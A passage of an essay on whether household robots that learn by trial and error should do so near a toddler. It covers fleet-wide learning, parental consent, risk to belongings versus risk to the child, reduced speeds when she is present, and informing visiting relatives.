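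If a robot's record compares well with a human's, that is a reason to let it do a job it has already learned, but not to let it learn the job next to a child. An ordinary kettle doesn't learn by trial and error, and a sensible human helper doesn't test a new way of holding a full one beside a toddler.

Companies can argue instead that small risks are worth taking because every robot in the fleet benefits. The argument is strong for cups. If 10,000 robots each break two cups while learning separately, they break 20,000, but if 100 of them learn first and share the results, they break only 200. There seems to be little reason to object if the owners in those 100 homes have agreed and the company replaces the cups.

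Benefits to the rest of the fleet rarely justify putting a toddler at risk. The company can learn lessons that apply to every home in a test kitchen or in homes without children, and a lesson that applies only to the toddler's home is of little use elsewhere. How toddlers behave around robots may be an exception, because a test kitchen can't show that. But if the parents agree, a robot can record how a child moves while the robot stands still or does something it already does safely.

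The adults can therefore accept some risk to their own belongings. They might let the robot break up to three plain mugs a year and keep the treasured ones on a shelf it may not touch. But they should not accept added risk to the toddler, even in return for a discount or a benefit to other homes. When she is in the room, the robot should carry nothing hot and return to its factory speed of 0.20 metres per second, even if it has certified 0.44 as safe in an empty kitchen.

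The robot's ordinary work still carries some risk, which the parents accept on their child's behalf when they buy the robot, as they do with a kettle or a car. A visiting grandparent can decide for herself, but only if someone tells her when she arrives that the robot is still learning. If she doesn't want to take part, the parents can switch off the learning until she goes home.
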